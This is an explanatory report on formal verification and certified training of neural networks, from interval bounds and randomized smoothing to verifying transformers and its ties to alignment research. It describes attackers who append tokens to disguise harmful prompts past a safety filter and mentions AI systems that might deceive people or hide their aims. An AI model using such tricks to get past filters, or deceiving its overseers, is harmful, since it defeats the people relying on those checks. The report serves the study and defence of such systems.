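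L_adv is the loss at an input an attack has found. It can be lower than the worst-case loss, because the attack may have missed a worse input. L_ver is the loss computed from bounds on the network's outputs, and it can be higher than the worst-case loss because those bounds may be loose. Adversarial training reduces L_adv, and the first certified training methods reduced L_ver.

The most successful bounds for this purpose are plain intervals. Each layer needs only a centre μ and a radius r for every quantity. A weighted sum with weights W and constants b turns them into

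μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), this calculation is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

A variant of the small network from the first section illustrates the effect on the weights. Give x2 an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, x1 + w·x2) + max(0, x1 − w·x2)

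With both inputs in [−1, 1], the true maximum of y is 2 for every w, but intervals give 2 + 2w. Training that reduces the interval bound therefore pushes w towards 0. At w = 0 the bound is exact, and the simplest verifier can prove y ≤ 2.5. But the network then ignores x2, which makes it less accurate if x2 contained useful information. Certified training probably reduces accuracy on real images in a similar way, by removing weights whose effects cancel, because intervals cannot account for the cancellation.

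### Why loose bounds train better

In experiments, the loosest bounds gave the best networks, even though tighter bounds bring L_ver closer to the worst-case loss. De Palma attributes this to the loosest bounds' relative smoothness and continuity.

DeepPoly's rule for the line below a ReLU can make its bounds jump when the weights change only slightly. Suppose a ReLU has input z in [−1, u] and output h. DeepPoly uses the lower line h ≥ 0 while u is at most 1 and switches to h ≥ z when u is larger. If a small change in the weights moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower limit on h drops from 0 to −1. The interval bound barely changes, from [0, 0.99] to [0, 1.01]. Each small training step is based on how the loss responds to tiny changes in the weights, and sudden jumps make that information misleading.

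The difficulty therefore lies in optimisation. De Palma cites work showing that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more functions, and a later attempt to make such training succeed by smoothing the loss.

Even training with intervals has to be phased in gradually. Sven Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018, increased ε over hundreds of passes through the data. They also used a weighted loss, κL + (1 − κ)L_ver, and lowered κ from 1 to 0 so that the network first learned to classify and then to be verifiable. CROWN-IBP, by Huan Zhang and others, uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN's tighter linear bounds for the output, and usually shifts back to intervals during training.

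### Mixing attacks and bounds

Newer methods combine both sides of the inequality. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Rudy Bunel, Alessio Lomuscio and three colleagues presented at ICLR in 2024, minimises

α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv

If the attack gives a loss of 0.2, the bounds give 3.0 and α is 0.1, the combined loss is 0.48. With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is training on the bound alone. De Palma calls a loss "expressive" if a parameter can move it continuously between these two ends, and considers this flexibility crucial to good results. (The α here has nothing to do with the slopes in α-CROWN.)

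SABR, from ETH Zurich, gets a similar effect by shrinking the box. It uses an attack to find a difficult input, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around that input.

Both methods minimise a training loss that may be lower than the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A complete verifier provides the proof after training. Methods like these became useful once branch and bound was fast enough to verify networks that interval bounds alone could not.

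De Palma's latest method, CC-Dist, adds a training term that pulls the network's internal values towards those of an adversarially trained "teacher". The classifier in the opening example, which had a certified accuracy of 1.2%, was such a teacher. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the term raised standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six training runs.

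### How high is certified accuracy now?

The table compares CC-Dist with the MTL-IBP networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition. It shows standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. De Palma's figures are averages of several runs, while each of Kaulen's comes from a single network.

| Data set | ε | Kaulen, MTL-IBP | De Palma, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5%, 66.0% | 81.6%, 64.4% |
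| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2%, 35.5% | 55.2%, 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2%, 27.8% | 43.9%, 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | – | 28.6%, 14.1% |

These accuracies are far too low for most practical uses. At ε = 8/255, De Palma's adversarially trained teacher classified 78.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so making the network verifiable lowered its accuracy by about 23 percentage points. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this ε. Networks whose architecture restricts how fast the output can change do better at this ε.

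Kaulen and colleagues doubt that the published numbers measure progress well. Every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report a single setting that compares well with earlier work. They tried 300 settings of each method on each benchmark and kept those that no other setting beat on both accuracies. With equal tuning, the older methods performed much better than their reputation suggested. CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of standard accuracy over the best published result on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, all four methods they compared, including the original interval method, contributed to the best set of results, and they conclude that progress there has stalled.

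They also object to the common practice of choosing settings on the test images. They followed it in their main comparison to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate images held back for tuning. The results were worse in every case. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably somewhat too high, although each proof is still valid.

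### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, another machine learning method, turns any classifier f into a new classifier g without analysing the inside of the network. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on the result, repeats this many times, and returns the most common answer.

Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer, A, on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that g still answers A for every image closer to x than

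r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and distance is straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm). If p_B is unknown, it can be replaced by its upper bound, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 0.58.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose f answers A on one side of a flat boundary and B on the other, and x lies on A's side at distance d from it. A noisy copy of x stays on A's side with probability p_A = Φ(d/σ), so d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). If x moves by less than d, it remains on A's side and A still wins more than half the votes. The proof shows that no other classifier with the same p_A can do worse than this one, so the radius d is valid for all of them.

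The guarantee is probabilistic because p_A must be estimated from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the answer A, p_A is, with 99.9% confidence, at least 0.99993, which limits r to about 3.8σ. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the certificate wrong. When the estimate is right, the certificate covers every image within the radius, including any chosen by an attacker. NNV3's probabilistic mode gives a weaker assurance, which concerns only random inputs.

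The results for handwritten digits in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) illustrate the limit on r. With σ = 0.25, basic smoothing certified 69.0% of the digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.00. With σ = 0.5, it certified 82.6% at 0.75 and 23.8% at 1.50. More noise permits larger radii, but on harder images it also obscures details the classifier needs.

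Smoothing scales further than verification because it only requires running the network, without computing bounds that loosen with depth or splitting the problem into cases. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing to ImageNet photographs, using a 256-by-256-pixel diffusion model to remove most of the noise before BEiT large, which is 88.6% accurate on clean images, classifies them. De Palma's largest experiment used ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

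However, g may need thousands of runs to classify one image, and its guarantee fits the ℓ2 norm better than the boxes verifiers use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If each can change by 8/255, the corners of the box are (8/255)·√3072, or 1.74, away from the image, so smoothing needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the box. Smoothing also certifies only g, not f, which is the network a VNN-COMP query would test.

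### What each side takes from the other

Certified training depends on verification software. De Palma, for example, computed interval bounds with auto_LiRPA, the α,β-CROWN team's library, and then ran OVAL with α,β-CROWN-style bounds to get the final certificates.

Verification in turn depends on robust training more than the phrase "the network as given" suggests. For at least seven of the 24 regular benchmarks of 2026, including CIFAR-100, ViT, YOLO and SafeNLP, the proposers had trained some or all of the networks to resist attacks or to be easier to verify. The competition's results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how verifiers perform on ordinarily trained networks.

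Kaulen's benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, is the clearest sign that the two fields need each other. He chose its instances from runs in which α,β-CROWN reached the 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 properties. Those timeouts alone took more than 800 hours. The last column below adds these undecided properties to the certified accuracy, as if they were all true.

| Network | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible |
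|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

At ε = 2/255, nobody can tell which of the two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust. The wide one has higher standard accuracy and lower certified accuracy, but it could turn out to be more robust if most of its undecided properties are true. At this ε, training has advanced further than verification, as Kaulen argues. That is not the case at 8/255, where a perfect verifier would add at most 1.3 points to either network's certified accuracy, so any large improvement has to come from training.

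It is also unclear whether researchers should respond with longer verification runs. When Kaulen and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, they cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, and the set of best settings stayed the same. For MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They want researchers to aim for networks that need little computation to verify, partly because the present approach favours groups with large computing clusters.

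### People and workshops in between

Several researchers have worked on both sides from early on. Lomuscio, from the VeriNet team, and Bunel, from the Oxford work on branch and bound, came from verification and co-wrote MTL-IBP. Zhang worked on both CROWN-IBP and α,β-CROWN, and Kolter on both the smoothing theorem and β-CROWN. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich produced both ERAN and SABR.

Kaulen is a more recent example. He presented CTRAIN, a library for certified training, at SAIV in 2025 and his comparison of training methods at ICML in 2026. He also helped organise that year's competition and entered SuperSimple in it.

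The two ICML workshops on formal verification gave such people a place to meet at a machine learning conference. The workshop papers include a rule that PyRAT uses to split input regions, as well as work on camera movements by the team behind the MetaRoom benchmark. Both then made their way back to formal methods researchers through VNN-COMP.

### Who pays, and for what

The 2026 competition report acknowledges support from the US Air Force, the German Research Foundation, five National Science Foundation grants and a trustworthy AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing. The French government's France 2030 investment plan supported De Palma's work. Kaulen and colleagues used computers at a German AI service centre, and Holger Hoos, the senior author, holds a Humboldt professorship. Of these three works,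 only the competition report names military funders.

Funding might explain why small control networks have lasted so long in the field. The Air Force has an obvious interest in aircraft controllers, and ACAS Xu was still a benchmark nine years after Reluplex, along with two new variants. But we can't tell from a list of grants what the funders asked for, and the benchmarks don't fit this explanation well, since control and stability account for about 9% of the 2026 instances, or 12% with the two variants, far less than local robustness.

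The contest's rankings included a bonus for speed until the organisers dropped it in 2025. But in 2021, according to Brix and colleagues, the organisers treated two times as equal if both were under one second or they differed by less than 0.2 seconds. The contest also pushed developers towards larger and more varied networks. In 2020 it had five benchmarks of simple networks. In 2022 it had twelve benchmarks, which included image segmentation networks and VGGNet16.

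The difficulty of the problem probably explains researchers' reliance on familiar tests and small gains more than prizes or grants do. A better objection to the rankings is that they reward tuning, since a developer can gain points by doing slightly better on a familiar problem. But certified training researchers also tune for small gains over the last paper, even though they have no yearly contest. Their standard test is still a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet, and at ε = 8/255 they have improved only marginally on the 2018 method.

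## How has the community responded to large language models?

The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP's ViT benchmark are built around attention, as language models are, but they are much smaller. One has two layers, the other has three, and neither has more than 76,000 parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team explains in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it kept the networks shallow and narrow because vision transformers are difficult to verify. GPT-2 can also read up to 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while the two vision transformers cut a 32-by-32-pixel photograph into only 4 or 16 patches and treat each patch like a word.

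The team also replaced layer normalisation, which transformers normally use, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides each token's numbers by their standard deviation, which changes with the input, so a verifier has to bound a quotient of two uncertain quantities. Batch normalisation divides by a constant once training is over, so a verifier can treat it as one more linear step.

### Why attention is hard to bound

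An attention head computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every token. Each is a list of weighted sums of the token's current numbers. To update a token, the head compares the token's query with the key of every token j, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using these weights:

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ)/√d

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ

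Here d is the number of entries in the query. The second formula is called softmax.

An attention score is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input. A plain ReLU network multiplies only by fixed weights, so its verifier doesn't have to bound such products. Suppose one entry of q and one entry of k can each move by up to r from their central values. The tightest planes above their product are too high by r² at the centre. In GPT-2, each score is the sum of 64 such products divided by 8, so the bound on it can be off by 8r². This error is 0.08 when r = 0.1 and 8 when r = 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so an error of 8 changes the result by a factor of about 3,000 before normalization.

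Branching also works less well on products than on ReLUs, because a product, like an S-shaped activation, stays curved after every split.

Softmax causes a different error, which two tokens are enough to show. Let both scores lie in [−1, 1] and let both values be 10. The weights add up to 1, so the output is always exactly 10. A verifier that bounds the two weights separately gets much wider ranges:

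| Method | Range of each weight | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Interval rules at every step | [0.07, 3.69] | [1.4, 73.9] |
| Best possible separate limits | [0.12, 0.88] | [2.4, 17.6] |
| Weights treated together | [0.12, 0.88] | exactly 10 |

The interval rules even allow a weight of 3.69, because they combine the largest numerator with the smallest denominator.

If the values are fixed, the exact range of the output is not hard to find. Raising one score moves the average towards that token's value and never past it, so the output moves in only one direction as any single score rises. Its extremes therefore occur where every score is at one of its limits. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises the softmax exactly to get tighter transformer bounds. But in a real attention head, the values depend on the same input as the weights, so the last formula contains another product of uncertain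 quantities.

These errors build up from layer to layer. Attention also spreads them between tokens, since a loose bound on one token loosens the bounds on every token that attends to it.

### What counts as the same text?

For an image classifier, a verifier can use a box of slightly brighter and darker pictures. Text has no equally natural set of small changes. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on certifying text classifiers, defines the synonyms S(w) of a word w as the k words whose embeddings are nearest to its own. An embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a word inside the network. The classifier is robust on a text w₁, …, w_N if its answer stays the same for every text w₁′, …, w_N′ in which

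each wᵢ′ is either wᵢ or a member of S(wᵢ)

A 20-word text with eight synonyms for each word has 9²⁰ versions, or more than 10¹⁹, which is too many to test one by one.

This definition is precise, but it doesn't quite capture sameness of meaning. Words with opposite meanings, such as "cheap" and "expensive", often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences. The definition also excludes every paraphrase that adds, drops or reorders words.

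Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, take synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and draw the smallest convex shape around the embeddings of each word and its synonyms. Each token's embedding may lie anywhere in its shape. This set covers all combinations of synonyms without listing them, but most of its points lie between words and correspond to no text, so a verifier can find a counterexample that nobody could type.

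It isn't clear that a language model should always predict the same next token when a word in its input is replaced with a synonym. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word this way, GPT-2's prediction changed in 21% of cases. Some of these changes are probably faults, but others may be harmless, because the most likely word after "a big" can differ from the most likely word after "a large". A text usually has many acceptable continuations, whereas an image classifier has one correct label to preserve.

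### Extending the old methods

Researchers began verifying transformers before chatbots made language models famous. In 2020 Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and three colleagues extended CROWN's linear bounds to small transformers that classify sentences. A year later, Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich extended zonotopes to softmax and products of variables. The group certified classifiers on long texts in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Both methods let a token's embedding vary while keeping the number of tokens fixed, so they cover substitutions but not insertions or deletions.

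Attention is still the main obstacle in 2026. Huang, Wei and colleagues, including Clark Barrett and other Marabou developers, wrote *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026). *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) propose further ways to tighten the analysis. In September 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University published ZonoGPT, which they present as a step towards an abstract domain (a family of shapes, such as zonotopes) for large GPT models. They belong to the NeuralSAT team. Of the eleven NeuralSAT papers in the 2026 competition report, only ZonoGPT has a language model in its title.

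*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to a complete language model, GPT-2. It tries to certify that the model's predicted next token stays the same when the input embeddings change slightly. GPT-2 scores 50,257 possible tokens, and computing the derivatives of all these scores was intractable, so the method builds its zonotope on a smaller number of them. With a safety multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 texts at ε = 0.002, but tests exposed some false certificates. With a multiplier of 2, the share fell to 40%, and the tests found no false certificates in 450 cases, 300 of which came from a much smaller model, BERT-tiny.

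This result warrants caution for two reasons. Raising a margin until tests find no more errors provides good evidence of soundness, but not a proof like DeepPoly's. The box is also extremely small. The embeddings of two different words usually differ by far more than 0.002, so the certificate probably doesn't cover replacing even one word.

More hardware helps with some of the difficulties. Vorobyov and Ilyushin lost precision when they split the verifier's computation across two graphics processors. They also tried splitting only the storage, so that each processor keeps half of every weight matrix, assembles the full matrix just before it is needed and then discards it. This gave the same bounds as a single processor and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide, fully connected networks. They used this method to complete a proof for the larger of the competition's two CIFAR-100 classifiers.

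Vorobyov and Ilyushin also found that the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN took up more memory than the weights during branch and bound. Storing a language model's weights across many processors is routine, but a verifier must also store slopes for the neurons and bounds for every open case, and these grow with both the length of the text and the size of the model. Their tests used fully connected networks and image classifiers, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a transformer.

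### Verifying a small part of the system

Among the 2026 benchmarks whose proposers have described them, only SafeNLP concerns text, and its network is much simpler than a transformer. Earlier work on verifying language systems mostly used film reviews, which have little to do with safety, so SafeNLP's proposers chose two other data sets. One contains questions that ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, which matters because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other contains medical queries that a chatbot might answer with harmful advice.

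The benchmark comes from a longer project, which Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, describe as a general methodology. It works in four steps:

1. A program makes variants of each sentence by changing characters and words, and a language model, Vicuna, rephrases the whole sentence.
2. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, converts the variants into embeddings.
3. The researchers draw the smallest box that contains all the embeddings, which in the benchmark have 30 dimensions.
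4. A verifier tries to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,200 parameters. It detects, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human.

If a verifier returns "unsat" for a box around variants of "Are you a robot?", the classifier will recognise every variant the researchers generated and any other sentence whose embedding falls inside the box. The proof doesn't cover new phrasings whose embeddings fall outside the box, or Sentence-BERT, the much larger network that computes the embeddings. It also doesn't show that the chatbot will answer truthfully once the classifier has recognised the question.

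A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because it is a list of 30 numbers and there may be no sentence with that embedding. Smaller boxes would contain fewer points that match no sentence and be easier to verify, but they would also contain fewer new phrasings.

The proposers suggest using verified classifiers as filters to screen the input to a larger system. This is sensible because a filter has a clear task and can be small. But the proof offers limited protection, since an attacker only needs to find a harmful request that the filter classifies as harmless.

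In 2024, Aounon Kumar and colleagues published a method that gives a guarantee about a filter without analysing its network. It protects against an attacker who disguises a harmful prompt by adding up to 20 tokens to the end. The method runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions made by erasing the last token, the last two, and so on up to the last 20. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt. One version is the harmful prompt without the attacker's addition, so if the filter would flag that, the system also rejects the disguised prompt. This argument holds for a filter of any size.

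The number of checks depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. If an attacker could have inserted up to five of a prompt's 100 tokens, in any positions, the filter would have to check about 79 million versions of the prompt. The extra checks give the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. Ladner and Althoff cite this work as an example of how poorly certified defences scale.

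### Settling for a statistical guarantee

A model that is too large to analyse can still be run many times. Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from a fixed distribution and the model answers all of them acceptably. If the model gave bad answers at a rate p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 6,905, this is 0.1%. So after 6,905 acceptable answers, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand prompts from this distribution get a bad answer.

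NNV3's probabilistic mode uses conformal inference, which applies similar reasoning to a range of outputs. It needs 9,230 samples to reach the same two percentages if one sample may lie outside the range. Tumlin and colleagues point out that the time the method takes depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its architecture. The method could therefore work on a language model, even though NNV3's other modes don't support attention. NNV3's sister tool, n2v, also offers conformal inference.

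Gagandeep Singh, one of ERAN's developers, and his group certify chatbots for bias. They sample sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group mentioned, then use the responses to calculate high-confidence limits on how likely the chatbot is to respond to such a set without bias.

A statistical certificate applies only to prompts drawn from the distribution it was calculated for, and attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Even without attackers, a failure rate just under one in a thousand allows almost 100,000 bad answers a day at 100 million prompts a day. A person or another language model also has to judge whether each answer was acceptable, and the calculation is valid only if these judgements are right.

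Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that does hold against attackers. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts it to mixture-of-experts models, in which a routing step sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. A small change to the input can change the route, and with it the weights the model uses. As with images, the certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so it doesn't cover the answer users normally see, which comes from a single unaltered prompt.

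### Using language models to write proofs

Some researchers use language models to write programs, specifications and proofs that other software can check, rather than trying to verify the models themselves. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules, so the user doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten can still be useful, because the checker rejects its failed attempts.

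SAIV has made AI for formal methods its second theme, alongside the verification of AI systems, and the VerifAI workshops present the same work to machine learning researchers. *Working Document -- Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (2025) cites systems that write specifications for programs, supply missing assertions in Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier), and combine language models with automated theorem provers. People who build neural network verifiers have also begun to use generative AI. Ladner and Althoff used it to write their proofs in the Lean language, and Lean's checker then confirmed them. Stanley Bak's group had a language model write Vibecheck.

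The proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches what the user meant. If the statement requires only that the output list be sorted, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Somebody has to translate the requirement from ordinary language into logic, and if a language model does this, the translation may be wrong even when the proof is correct.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a language model to catch such mistakes. The training data consist of requirements, candidate translations and correct reference translations. Z3, an SMT solver, determines whether each candidate is logically equivalent to its reference, and the model learns to predict the result from the requirement and the candidate alone. In use, it scores translations without needing a reference. Its remaining errors clustered in particular kinds of formula, including those about operations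 on individual bits, so the researchers added difficult wrong translations of these kinds to the training data. The model is itself a neural network that nobody has verified, so this step, the weakest in the process, still relies on testing.

This work addresses the safety of software written by a language model, not the behaviour of the model itself. A proof that a program sorts its input correctly remains valid whatever else the model that wrote the program does. The approach does not apply to a chatbot that gives medical advice, because there is no program to check.

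### Can proofs reach the models themselves?

The case against verifying large language models is that they are too large and that their desired behavior is hard to specify. Even on the tiny networks of the ViT benchmark, the winner of the 2026 competition left 77 of 200 properties unsolved. Ladner and Althoff accept that current verifiers do not scale to a full language model, and add that bounds carried through many attention layers often become too loose to be useful. A faster verifier would still need a mathematical definition of a harmful answer, which is as hard to write as a definition of a picture of a cat.

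Ladner and Althoff are optimistic about verifying large language models because a proof can be built in parts. They have verified properties of individual GPT-2 components and propose to combine such results. They would assign each block of the model a box of allowed inputs. The verifier would then bound the block's outputs for that box and check that they fit inside the next block's box. If they fit at every step, the separate proofs together prove a property of the whole model, and no query covers more than one block. The NeuralSAT team presented a related method for other networks at NeurIPS in 2025.

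The boxes do not fit yet. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff used a box that was about five times too small. They suggest spending more time on tighter bounds, enlarging the next box, or retraining a block so that its outputs vary less.

Enlarging a box also enlarges the output range of its block, and therefore the next box. If each block's output range were 1.5 times as wide as its input range, 12 blocks would widen the range by a factor of about 130. Retraining avoids this, and Ladner and Althoff call for language models designed with verification in mind. But networks trained for easy verification have so far been much less accurate than ordinary ones on image classification, and nobody has measured how the same training would affect a large language model.

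Splitting the model into blocks could solve the size problem if the ranges stop growing, but researchers would still lack a definition of a harmful answer. The properties they can feasibly verify are narrower, for example that a filter keeps flagging a request after certain wording changes, or that the next token stays the same.

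## How much contact has there been with AI alignment researchers?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and much of it concerns systems that might deceive people or misuse their autonomy. Alignment researchers and the people who build verifiers both want more than a good test score before anyone relies on a network. The verification competition has had little to do with alignment researchers. Verification researchers have had more contact with the field, and some had early grants from AI safety funders or later moved into alignment work. Since 2024 the two fields have also both studied the internal workings of trained networks.

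### Counting citations and speakers

Reference lists give a rough measure of contact. Ladner and colleagues cite 144 works in the 2026 competition report, and judging by the titles, none is about alignment. The closest are three papers behind the SafeNLP benchmark, one of which has "chatbot deception" in its title and could count as alignment under a generous definition.

The count is limited because a paper's title may not show its connection to alignment, and one report covers only one year. A competition report also cites mainly the papers that tool teams and benchmark proposers supply, so it would cite few alignment papers even if the researchers who wrote it read them regularly.

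The symposium offers more evidence of contact. Giacobbe and Lukina list six invited speakers for SAIV 2025, including one from the alignment field, Nora Ammann, who worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. For 2026, the organisers invited a talk on interpreting, probing and steering the internal representations of networks, which alignment researchers also study. These invitations show the organisers were interested, but they are weaker evidence of contact than joint papers.

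In the other direction, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) cites seven works on verifying neural networks. One is by Chih-Hong Cheng, who co-organised the first FoMLAS workshop, and two colleagues. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, funded the project. Because the paper is about proofs, it had more reason than most alignment papers to cite verification work, so alignment researchers in general are probably less familiar with that work than these citations suggest.

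Verification was part of the AI safety agenda before most of the tools existed. In 2015, two years before Reluplex came out, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* divided the research on making AI robust into verification, validity, security and control. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote it to accompany an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology.

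### Early grants, DeepMind and Stanford

The Future of Life Institute also gave out research grants. One supported Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill of Stanford, who built a machine learning system with a machine-checked proof that its code was correct. They published it in 2017, the same year Dill co-wrote the Reluplex paper.

Another grant helped pay for *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Liang. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of alignment research, also contributed. The three trained a small digit classifier together with a certificate showing that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the test error above 35%. Steinhardt had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the best-known early alignment agendas.

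DeepMind had a team for robust and verified machine learning. In March 2019, Pushmeet Kohli and three colleagues published an essay that presented adversarial testing, robust training and formal verification as ways to make networks meet a specification. They acknowledged that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and suggested that systems would have to learn part of the specification from human feedback.

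Some of the team's members later worked on alignment. Jonathan Uesato and Po-Sen Huang each co-wrote a paper on certified training that Ladner and colleagues cite. In 2022 both co-wrote the paper on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained on people's judgements of whether its answers broke a set of rules. This was a move away from verification, as Sparrow came with no proofs. A count of cited works misses this link between the two fields because the researchers wrote about different subjects in each.

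At Stanford, Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer, who also co-wrote Reluplex, have been co-directors of the Stanford Center for AI Safety. The centre's work overlapped with alignment research less than its name suggests, because much of it concerns aircraft, cars and other systems whose designers can say what counts as a failure. Alignment researchers often worry about systems for which designers can't do this.

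### Guaranteed safe AI

The clearest example of contact is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper from May 2024. Its 17 authors include alignment researchers such as Joar Skalse and Stuart Russell, the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Christian Szegedy, who discovered adversarial examples. Other authors include Ammann, Barrett from the Marabou team, and Ding Zhao, who co-wrote the papers on camera movement behind the MetaRoom benchmark. The first author, David Dalrymple, set up Safeguarded AI, a research programme at ARIA based on the same ideas.

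The paper proposes that a guarantee have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Most VNN-COMP queries have no world model. They check whether a network's outputs stay within set limits, and someone else has to work out what those outputs do to an aircraft or a power grid. Daggitt's example of a car in a crosswind comes closer to the full scheme. The car's equations of motion and the limits on wind and sensor error form the world model, and staying on the road is the specification.

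As in that example, a network verifier would supply only one part of a larger proof. The position paper leaves open how to build a world model for a system that talks to millions of people, and contains no experiments.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's weights and internal values to work out which algorithm the network has learned. Alignment researchers have put a lot of effort into it, partly because a system's internals might reveal aims that its answers do not. Gross and colleagues used it to shorten proofs.

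They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no other hidden layers. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The team wanted to prove a lower limit on this accuracy without running a model on every sequence.

First they examined how the models worked. The head attends more to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 5, 20, 19, 3, about 77% of the attention goes to 20 and almost all the rest to 19. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, so 20 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a second path that carries the last number directly to the output.

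Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain computation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The second is a record of running that computation on one model's weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

An intermediate proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose a sequence contains its largest number, a different last number and two other numbers. If the model is right on the simpler sequences in which the remaining places hold only one kind of smaller number, it is also right on the original sequence. For 20, 9, 5, 12, these simpler sequences include 20, 9, 9, 12 and 20, 5, 5, 12. The computation therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it can assume the worst order for each.

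Even shorter proofs go through only pairs and bound the remaining effects separately, which loses information as interval bounds do. Suppose f = 10y and g = −10y, where y is 0 or 1. Their sum is always 0, but their separate minimums, 0 and −10, add up to −10. The team reduced the loss by moving the average effect of y from g to f before taking the minimums. In this example, both f and g become 0, so the bound is exact.

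The table shows averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Pairs, with averages moved | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Pairs, without moving averages | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Pairs, with a crude error bound on the direct path | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

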